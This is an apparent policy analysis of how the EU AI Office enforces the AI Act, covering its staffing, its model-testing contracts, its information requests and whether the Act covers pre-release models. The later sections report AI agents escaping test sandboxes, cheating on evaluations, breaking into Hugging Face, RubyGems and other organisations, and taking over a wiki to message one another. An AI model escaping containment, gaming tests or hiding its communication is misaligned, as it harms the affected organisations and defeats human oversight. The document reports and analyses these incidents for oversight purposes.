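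Other counts of the safety unit are slightly higher. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament before August that it had more than 40 people. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office...* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New York Times put the unit at about 40 in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Normal staff turnover can account for differences of two or three people.

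The best estimate is therefore about 40 specialists in testing and risk, or about 70 people including compliance staff. The higher figure probably overstates the effort spent supervising model providers, because the compliance unit also handles the rest of the Act.

The office has grown steadily, but more slowly than planned. When the Commission announced it in May 2024, Kroet reported a planned staff of 140, about 80 of them still to be recruited. That December, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, counted about 85 staff, with only 30 or so working on the Act itself. He complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that the Commission had spread promised posts across unrelated work. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 people and hoped to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 it was still 15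 short of that total.

### The 38 new posts and the 2027 budget

The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for the office's "new enforcement tasks". The number comes from the December 2025 slides, in which the Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time staff for the AI systems, such as model makers' own chatbots, that the AI Omnibus was about to place under its supervision. It planned to move 15 people from other work and hire the other 38. Most of the new capacity was therefore meant for supervising AI systems, and the proposal would do less for model testing than it might appear.

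The Commission defended the request by estimating that national authorities would have needed 117 staff between them if they had kept responsibility for these systems. Centralising the work saves posts overall, but only if the Commission fills its own posts.

It is unclear when the AI Office will gain the extra staff. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was "now expanding" the office by 38 people, but Soares had reported a day earlier that the posts were only a proposal and depended on the 2027 EU budget. Politis helps explain the difference. The Commission had already advertised contract jobs in the two enforcement units, but expected the roughly 40 positions to become available during 2027. It wanted to pay for them from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. By early December 2026 there was no clear public confirmation that the 2027 budget would cover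 the positions, so they should not yet count towards the office's staff.

Pay is only one of the obstacles to recruiting technical staff for the AI Office. Its job adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay very little tax. That is a good salary in academia, but Transformer notes that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. Applicants must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The office has still attracted some strong specialists, including people from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. At least two of its staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

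### What it takes to test a frontier model

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether the Lyon firm's most advanced model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The testers first need a risk model, a description of how the harm could happen. It would set out who might try, what they already know, where they would normally get stuck and how much help from an AI would be too much. Without that last threshold, the Commission wouldn't know whether to act if the model answered 60% of difficult virology questions correctly.

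The testers then need suitable access to the model, which may mean its weights or a version without the filters that make the public one refuse dangerous questions. The Commission can demand this access, but its staff must know what to ask for and notice if the firm provides a less capable model.

Standard question sets are the cheapest tests, but many are public, so the model may have seen the answers during training. A high score could then reflect memory more than ability. Private tests avoid this problem but take specialists much longer to write. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get around a model's safeguards, can find weaknesses that fixed questions miss.

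An uplift study measures more directly how much a model helps people. Researchers give two groups the same task, usually a harmless one that requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. One group can use the model, and the other can use only ordinary sources such as the internet. If 10 of 40 people succeed without the model and 18 of 40 succeed with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, from 25% to 45%. That difference falls just short of the usual statistical standard for ruling out chance, so the researchers would need more participants, and recruiting and supervising them can take months.

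Testing an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions by itself, requires a lot of computing power. In a cyberattack test, the model might attack 200 simulated computer networks ten times each, for two hours per attempt, which comes to 4,000 hours. Running 100 copies of the model at once would cut this to 40 hours, but the office would need the hardware or would have to rely on the provider's servers. The Commission noted in its slides on the bodies that will certify high-risk AI that assessing general-purpose AI takes large clusters of specialised chips.

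Interpreting a failure may be the hardest part of testing. A model that fails to break into a network in these tests may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Providers have good reason to challenge a bad result, and they know their own models better than anyone. The AI Office therefore needs people who can explain and defend the test method in detail, even if someone else ran the test.

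### What the AI Office buys from contractors

The AI Office has bought in help with nearly every stage of this work. In spring 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a coming tender worth €9.08 million, in six lots. Five cover particular risks:

- cyber offence (€2 million);
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (€1.8 million);
- loss of control (€1.8 million);
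- harmful manipulation (€1.2 million);
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way AI and society affect each other (€1.2 million).

That leaves about €1.1 million for the sixth lot, which pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing AI agents.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists tasks for the contractors that closely follow the stages of an evaluation. For each of the five risks, they hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models and thresholds. They write new tests that only the Commission will have, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and draw up a standard procedure and reporting template. The Commission can also order red-teaming and uplift studies as needed, and the contractors regularly brief it on new models and incidents.

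The contract for weapons risks went to a group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists the main partners as SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI. The contract runs for three years and includes assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy that helped the office prepare the General-Purpose AI Code, won work on sociotechnical risks.

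Touzet's comments on staffing carry weight because SaferAI works closely with the AI Office and should know its limits. They carry less than they otherwise would because SaferAI also publicly campaigns for stronger enforcement and earns money from evaluations. A provider facing a case based on SaferAI's work might well cite these interests to challenge the evidence.

FAR.AI announced its selection on 2 February 2026, six months before the enforcement powers began, which left little time to build private tests from scratch. The funding is also modest. If all the contracts run for three years, the tender provides about €3 million a year for five very different risks, and one large uplift study could use up a noticeable share of one lot's budget.

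The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) provides some expertise to DG CONNECT. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, a model with strong cyberattack abilities. Voluntary offers like this are useful, but a company can choose which model to offer and on what terms.

### The comparison with the UK

The obvious comparison is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Transformer reported that it had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's initial €46.5 million. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

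Comparing 250 people with the AI Office's 145 understates the difference, because half of the AI Office's staff do not work mainly on enforcement. The fairest available comparison is probably between the institute's 90 technical staff and the AI Office's safety unit of about 40, which includes some people without technical backgrounds. By that measure, the UK had at least twice as many specialists, and had them a year earlier.

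However, the UK had no equivalent of the AI Act for them to enforce. An AI company could refuse the institute the access it wanted without facing the kind of penalty the Commission can impose. The Commission's legal power cannot make up for a badly designed test, but it can give a small team access to material that a larger team without that power might never see.

### Whether the office is too small

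Voss argued in 2024 that the safety and compliance units should have more than 200 people by the end of 2025, the size Virkkunen had promised for the team enforcing the Digital Services Act. The units had about a third of that when enforcement began. In autumn 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents hacked other companies' systems, Voss said enforcement of the Act was still "not on the level" he wanted. His criticism is harder for the Commission to dismiss as partisan because he belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

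Pour Demain, one of the policy organisations that later wrote to EU leaders about enforcement, set a lower target over a longer period. It recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Christoph reports the recommendation but not the method behind it, so the exact number deserves less confidence than the general call for more staff. Reaching 160 would mean more than doubling the present 72, even if all 72 worked only on models. If the 38 new posts go mainly to AI systems, as the Commission first intended, they will add few staff for supervising models.

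The best argument against these targets is that very few companies make the most capable models, and Touzet wants the office to concentrate on those. If there were ten such companies, a safety unit of 38 could assign nearly four people to each. That is enough to read a company's safety reports closely and question its engineers, but it is a small team for independently testing five kinds of risk, especially if the company releases several models a year.

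Contractors can fill some of the gap, but Christoph warns that there are even fewer independent evaluators qualified to test frontier models than there are staff in the office. AI companies and other governments want the same people. The office also needs its own experts to choose contractors, check their work and decide what the results mean in law. If it hired more contractors without adding staff, it would eventually be unable to judge their work.

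On these numbers, the AI Office can probably carry out a few thorough evaluations with outside help. It does not have the staff to test every major new model, so it will have to rely on the companies' own results for most of them. Its choice of targets is therefore important, and providers that expect to be a low priority will be less deterred from breaking the rules.

The European Commission is more confident. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it told companies that the AI Office had established the structures and skills it needed to use its powers. The Commission also expected to continue, and perhaps intensify, technical dialogues with providers.

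No formal evaluation under Article 92 was publicly known by early December 2026. The Commission could have started one confidentially, and its staff or contractors can also test a public chatbot as ordinary customers. But the AI Office has yet to show publicly that it can obtain deep access to a frontier model, test it and defend the result against the company that built it.

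## The first requests for information to model providers

The AI Office sent its first formal letters to model providers on 24 August 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information". The date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of model providers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, which fits that date (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some coverage instead gives 1 September, the day the Commission confirmed the letters to the wider press.

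More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests for information, a Commission spokesman said on 26 August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026) reports that the Commission repeated the number on 1 September. Both articles treat it as the total number of companies questioned. Euractiv applies it only to questions about copyright, and describes questions about security as a separate exercise.

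These accounts are compatible if nearly every company got the copyright questions and a smaller group also got the security ones. Mätzler's description supports this reading, because providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. "More than 30 in total" is therefore the safest figure. The Commission has not said how many companies had to answer the security questions.

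### Questions about security, outside testing and use

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models against theft, whether by people or by an AI. This protection covers both cybersecurity and the physical security of buildings and machines. If the Lyon firm's model has 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, it is a 200-gigabyte file, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copied it could run the model without the firm's filters or monitoring. In a theft by an AI, a model would copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control, where the developer could no longer switch it off.

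The Commission also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with the safety recommendations they receive. A company can truthfully say that independent experts tested its model even if those experts had only three days with the public version. It can also release the model despite their warnings. The AI Office has too few staff to test most models itself, so it needs to know how far it can trust others' tests.

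The last security topic was how developers monitor the use of a model after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for an account used for weeks to ask for help with break-ins. A company that has published a model's weights cannot see what most users do, and would have to explain how it manages the risk without that information.

Not every developer of an advanced model got these questions. Virkkunen confirmed that some had, and explained that the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with others. Whether a company received a letter therefore doesn't show if the Commission suspects it or is satisfied with it, since a company without one may have already answered the questions.

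### Questions about copyright and training data

The copyright letters went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not replied to the Commission's informal questions about copyright. Many developers had until then published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv. OpenAI told Axios that it does publish summaries (*Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026).

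The Commission wrote a template for the summary in July 2025. *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, published by the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC), reproduces the announcement. A provider must give an overview of the data, list the main collections and explain its other sources. The Commission intended this partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights. A novelist who finds a well-known collection of pirated books on the Lyon firm's list can take that evidence to a lawyer, but would learn almost nothing if the firm wrote only that it used "publicly available internet data".

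Older models have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary is not always a breach. The AI Office first has to establish when each model came onto the market.

Even if all 22 companies on the Commission's list of signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code received a letter, the total means that at least nine other companies did too. The Commission was therefore writing to companies well outside the group it normally deals with, and some of them may have had little contact with the AI Office before.

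The European Parliament had pressed for action on copyright in a resolution. The European Commission (2026), in its July 2026 reply, summarised the resolution as a call for full enforcement of EU law, more transparency and fair pay for rights holders, with particular concern for the news media. The letters address only part of this. The AI Office can check whether a provider has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but under the Act's preamble it should not assess that data work by work for copyright compliance. Courts still decide whether a company infringed the copyright in a particular novel.

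Technology companies object most to what a copyright policy might have to include. Wham (2026), in the trade group article *Copyright & AI*, argues against making developers support opt-out systems that the group considers ineffective and expensive. The group wants the Commission to back international standards instead. Developers that collect text from millions of websites do need opt-outs that software can read. But that is a weak reason for a company not to publish a summary of its data, which it can do before anyone agrees on an opt-out standard.

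### What a "simple" request means

Other EU laws distinguish a "simple" request for information from a formal decision requiring it. In competition cases and under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a company for giving misleading information in reply to a simple request, but not for ignoring the request. A decision obliges the company to answer, and the company can challenge it in court.

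The AI Act's rules for model providers do not make this distinction. Article 91 mentions only requests, and Article 101 allows a fine when a provider has "failed to comply with a request", as worded in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Read literally, this means a provider can be fined for not answering even a simple request. Euractiv describes a gentler process, in which the Commission sends a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

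The second letter is a sensible extra step because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct. A company that had received only one letter, headed "simple", could argue that it thought a reply was optional. That argument would be hard to make after two. Article 101 does not mention late answers separately, but the deadline is part of the request, so a provider that misses it has arguably failed to comply.

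A misleading answer is riskier for a company than a late one. Suppose the Lyon firm writes that its web crawler respects every opt-out, although its engineers know the crawler ignores one common format. The Commission could fine the firm for the answer alone, up to the same maximum as for having no copyright policy. The Digital Services Act, by comparison, caps fines for bad information at 1% of turnover. Under the procedural regulation, the Commission can also reopen a case it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

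In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot force a company to admit a breach, but can require it to provide facts and existing documents, even if these help to prove one. The same principle would probably apply to requests under the AI Act. A provider could refuse to say whether it broke the law, but would have to explain which opt-outs its crawler reads.

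### Recipients, deadlines and replies

The Commission has not published a list of recipients or the deadlines. The Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web says in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the Commission withheld the names because these were only simple requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

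Mätzler gives some idea of what the AI Office expected providers to have done by then. They should have worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose and carried systemic risk, written their documentation, and appointed a representative if they needed one. They should also have signed the General-Purpose AI Code or found another way to do what its three chapters require. A provider that hadn't used the first year to prepare would have had to write the documents and the reply at the same time, instead of answering largely from existing files.

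The Commission has confirmed only OpenAI and Anthropic by name as recipients. In October, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the remarks from Euronews, which linked the requests to incidents that summer in which the companies' AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Virkkunen's three topics match those in the August letters almost exactly, so it is unclear whether the two companies first heard from the AI Office in August or October. Both have replied, and the Commission sent follow-up questions about the incidents.

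Almost nothing is known about the other replies. The Commission has not said how many companies answered on time or whether it had to send any second requests. The copyright letters should at least lead to some public information, because a company that complies has to publish its summary, but answers about security can stay confidential indefinitely.

### The dispute over how hard to enforce

Before August, SaferAI and others wrote to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen because they wanted their view on record before the Commission took its first decisions. They asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". According to Soares, their main argument was that the credibility of the whole system depends on the Commission imposing penalties where appropriate. Companies will look at what happens to others that spend too little on compliance when deciding how much to spend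 themselves.

These groups got part of what they wanted from the August letters. The Commission acted within a month and asked about cybersecurity, which Chloé Touzet of SaferAI had suggested as a starting point. Touzet had also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. The Commission also wrote to more than 30 companies, which fits less well with Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few with the most capable models. But checking whether a company has published a summary takes far less expertise than judging its security, so the copyright letters probably took up little of the AI Office testers' time.

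In their November letter to the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked for the full sequence of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they argued that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that AI systems had attacked European computer systems after their developers lost control of them. They also argued that strict enforcement would benefit European companies.

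National leaders do not enforce the rules for models, and they cannot order the Commission to open a case or fine a provider. But they can influence the AI Office's budget and support the Commission if the United States retaliates, so they are a reasonable audience for the letter.

The European Commission prefers "constructive dialogue" because of its experience in the first year. It says its technical talks with developers of the most advanced models gave it information and were meant to improve how the developers assess and reduce risks. It adds that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are carrying it out. Talks can also be faster than a formal case, because engineers can explain a problem before lawyers have to agree on the wording.

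Companies and their advisers make a similar case for patience. Mätzler, who represents providers, calls the earlier supervision "very cooperative". Patrick Van Eecke of the law firm Cooley, who advises companies on the Act, told Axios it was "a messy piece of legislation". If competent lawyers disagree about what a duty requires, an early fine may punish a company for guessing wrong. That argument is strongest for broad duties such as reducing systemic risk. It is weak for a company that has published no training-data summary a year after the duty began, with a template available.

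Industry is also divided. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies in Europe, criticised the EU's "silence" after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Many smaller companies build on models they did not train and cannot inspect, so they have reason to want stricter supervision of the companies that make those models.

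The events of 2026 partly support the critics. The EU spent months seeking access to Mythos before Anthropic agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. Some of the copyright letters went to companies that had ignored informal questions. Euronews reported that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Dialogue fell short in each case, but in the last two the Commission then made formal requests, as its approach is supposed to work.

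### Pressure from the United States

The Trump administration's objections predate the AI Act's enforcement powers. In August 2025, the United States threatened tariffs on countries whose laws target technology companies (Kroet, 2025, *EU tech chief to 'fight back' against Trump's allegations, Commission says*). Members of the European Parliament complained that Virkkunen was absent from the debate, and a Commission spokesperson promised that she would "fight back" against unfounded claims.

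The dispute flared up again in July 2026 over the Commission's €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest platforms can use their market power. Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" and, The Next Web reports, threatened "substantial" tariffs. The fine had nothing to do with AI models, but his reaction showed the Commission how the US might respond to a large AI Act fine against an American company.

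Virkkunen has responded to the charge of unfair treatment by saying that American, Asian and European companies must all follow the rules when they do business in Europe, as Kroet reported in January 2026. The August letters support this, since they went to companies on all three continents. The strictest duties still fall mainly on American companies, because they make most of the leading models, so an American government can see a neutral rule as a burden on its own industry.

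There is no public evidence that the threats delayed enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office sent its letters only weeks after Trump's warning. This is limited reassurance, because a request for information demands little of a company, and Washington has little to protest about when the recipient is unnamed. A fine or an order to withdraw an American model would be a much harder test. The political risk may have eased since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times found that the EU hoped a weakened Trump would make a global agreement on AI more likely. But the president still has considerable power over tariffs.

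### The position in early December 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, order or fine against a model provider under the AI Act. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported on 4 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or slip to January.

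If they do, the Commission will have taken four to five months from gaining its powers to opening its first case. Under the Digital Services Act, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023, just under four months after the largest platforms' duties began. By that comparison, the AI Office is not unusually slow, although it had the advantage of a year of talks with providers beforehand.

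## The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as a test of the law's reach

The Commission may open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that happened while the companies were testing models. These would make an awkward first case because the Act mainly regulates models and systems that companies supply to others, and exempts much of the research and testing that comes before. To fine either company over the incidents themselves, the Commission would have to show that the exemption does not apply.

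### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test. OpenAI first attributed the break-in to two models, including its flagship, Sol. In a later technical report, OpenAI said that a research model it used only internally had the "broadest confirmed role", as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

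*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live machines and downloaded four private code repositories. On 1 October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the July break-in, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. It also reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The warnings matter legally because OpenAI would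 struggle to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable when it had seen the problem in May.

Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. According to Faisal, it checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models with internet access they should not have had. It stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, notified the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

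Two earlier OpenAI cases became public in September. In one, which took place in May, agents infiltrated RubyGems, a site that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language. RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks. In the other case, agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, using it to pass messages to one another and writing about 18,000 posts.

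Google also reported an incident, saying on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### What the companies told the AI Office

Officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before going public. The officials expected more information from both companies and had not decided whether to follow up formally, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). They did not describe the companies' briefings as formal incident reports. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also says that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office.

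Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he used the case to call for a more active AI Office. The officials were better placed than Benifei to know what the AI Office had received, since a member of Parliament might not hear about a confidential briefing. His complaint more fairly describes what everyone else knew, since the first public account came from OpenAI.

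In August, the AI Office wrote to model providers asking about security in general, but by October it was asking about these incidents. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Five days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. The Commission wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations, Stanciuc reports.

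The Commission asked further questions in November. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that, four months after the first briefings, the AI Office was not sure it had a complete list. Its scientific panel had already raised the concern that many incidents might go unreported.

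### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 55, a company whose model carries systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay" and describe possible corrective measures. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
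- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while Article 55 is about models. This is probably a minor problem, because an agent is a system built on a model, and the European Commission has told companies that the rules for both apply to agents. A bigger limitation is that the definition depends on harm. If an agent escapes from a test and spends a week on the internet without damaging anything, the company may have no serious incident to report, even though it has learned that it can't contain the agent.

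The General-Purpose AI Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, defines "undue delay" in days. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code is broader than the Act here, because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A signatory that misses the five-day deadline breaks a voluntary commitment, but it breaks the law only if the cybersecurity breach also caused one of the harms in Article 3.

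The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. If an agent from the Lyon firm breaks into a supplier's server on 1 March and the firm finds out on 20 March, it has until 25 March to report. A firm that monitors its agents badly will therefore report later without missing the deadline, although the poor monitoring might breach its duty to reduce risks. This matters in the German wiki case because outside researchers discovered the takeover.

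| Incident | Known effects | Models | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May 2026 | New registrations closed for four days; more than 500 malicious files | OpenAI agents; release status unclear | No formal report when the case became public in September |
| German wiki, spring 2026 | About 18,000 posts; no measurable harm | OpenAI agents; release status unclear | A formal report, on an undisclosed date |
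| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Code run on live machines; private code copied | Sol and an internal research model | A briefing before publication |
| Three organisations, disclosed July 2026 | Unauthorised access | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased test model | A briefing before publication |

The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest case of a serious incident among the four. It was a cybersecurity breach by any ordinary meaning, and copying private code could count as serious harm to property. If the agents also reached personal data, OpenAI may have had to report it as a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that providers may not have to report similar ones in future.

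Anthropic's incidents probably fall into the Code's five-day category too, if the access was serious enough. If Anthropic knew of them when it stopped its tests on 23 July, it had until 28 July to report them. The public learned of the incidents on 30 July, and the Commission has said only that it heard before then, so Anthropic could have met the deadline or missed it by up to two days.

The RubyGems incident is a closer case. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents the lack of a report as a failure to follow the rules, but also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Closing registrations for four days disrupted a site that many programmers use, but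 the closure is harder to describe as serious harm to property and was certainly not irreversible.

OpenAI did report the wiki takeover, which had caused no measurable harm. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed the report but would not say when it arrived. He added that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take. Oddly, OpenAI reported the incident on a disused wiki but had not reported one on a working site that had to turn new users away. The two decisions suggest that the reporting threshold is unclear even to a company with extensive legal resources.

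Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events. The EU duty may therefore be the only one that applies to an American company.

### Whether the Act covers a model before its release

Being based in the United States does not exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from the Act, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web. It applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for distribution or use as part of a business. The dispute is about models that a company has not yet supplied to anyone.

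Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. How these exclusions apply in practice depends on what the company does with the model.

Suppose the Lyon firm sells one model to the public and then tests it again. The exemption does not cover those tests because they come after the release. The firm's engineers also use an unreleased model every day to write the chatbot's code. The Act's preamble suggests that the duties should not apply to a model used in purely internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The coding model might not meet those conditions. The exemption best fits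 a third model, which has never left the research team and whose abilities the team is still studying.

Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model falls outside the Act just because they only use it internally. This matters more as AI companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones. If internal use never counted, a company could run its most capable model for months, give that model access to the company's most sensitive systems, and have no obligations to the AI Office until it decided to sell it.

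The Commission's best textual argument comes from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. That word would add little if the duty began only at release. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply across a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. If OpenAI built its research model on the same pre-training run as a model it sells, the Commission could argue that the two are versions of one model and that the duties already covered both.

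An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a narrower argument, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reproduces. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

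Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, rejects this. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

Scannell's side has the stronger argument about escapes. Supplying a model is a business activity, and nobody at OpenAI supplied anything to Hugging Face. The comparison with a virus is a good reason to have a rule for escapes, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The Commission could point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accident doesn't fit that definition well. EU courts also expect a law to be clear before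 a company can be fined under it.

The word "development" in Article 55 is harder for Scannell's side to explain. A defence lawyer could reply that a company must deal with risks that arose during a model's development only once it sells the model. That reading is possible, but it would leave the AI Office powerless during the months when a company first discovers what a dangerous model can do. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He attributes the difficulty to the Act's design as product legislation, which centres on the moment when a product reaches the market.

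Anthropic is in a weaker position than OpenAI on the text, because Faisal describes only one of its three models as unreleased. If Opus 4.7 was already on sale in the EU when it broke into an outside organisation, the test came after its release and the exemption should not apply. OpenAI can point to the large role of its internal research model, although the Commission could make a similar argument about Sol if it was on sale in the EU by then. OpenAI is in the weaker position on the official's argument about effects, because the effects of the Hugging Face break-in on EU customers are public knowledge. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has publicly shown that any of the three organisations in Anthropic's case has a link to the EU.

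### What the Commission could do

If the Act applies, the Commission's most promising case is probably about risk assessment rather than late reporting. Both companies told the Commission about the July incidents within weeks at most, but OpenAI had seen its models reaching the internet almost two months earlier. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* states that providers must address risks including loss of control and cyberattacks. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

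A second obstacle is that all four incidents took place before the Commission could impose fines, so both companies could object that a penalty was retroactive. To avoid that objection, the Commission could look for a failure that continued into August, such as a company still running agents without having fixed the weaknesses it found in July. If OpenAI had to file a report on RubyGems and did not, that could also be a continuing breach.

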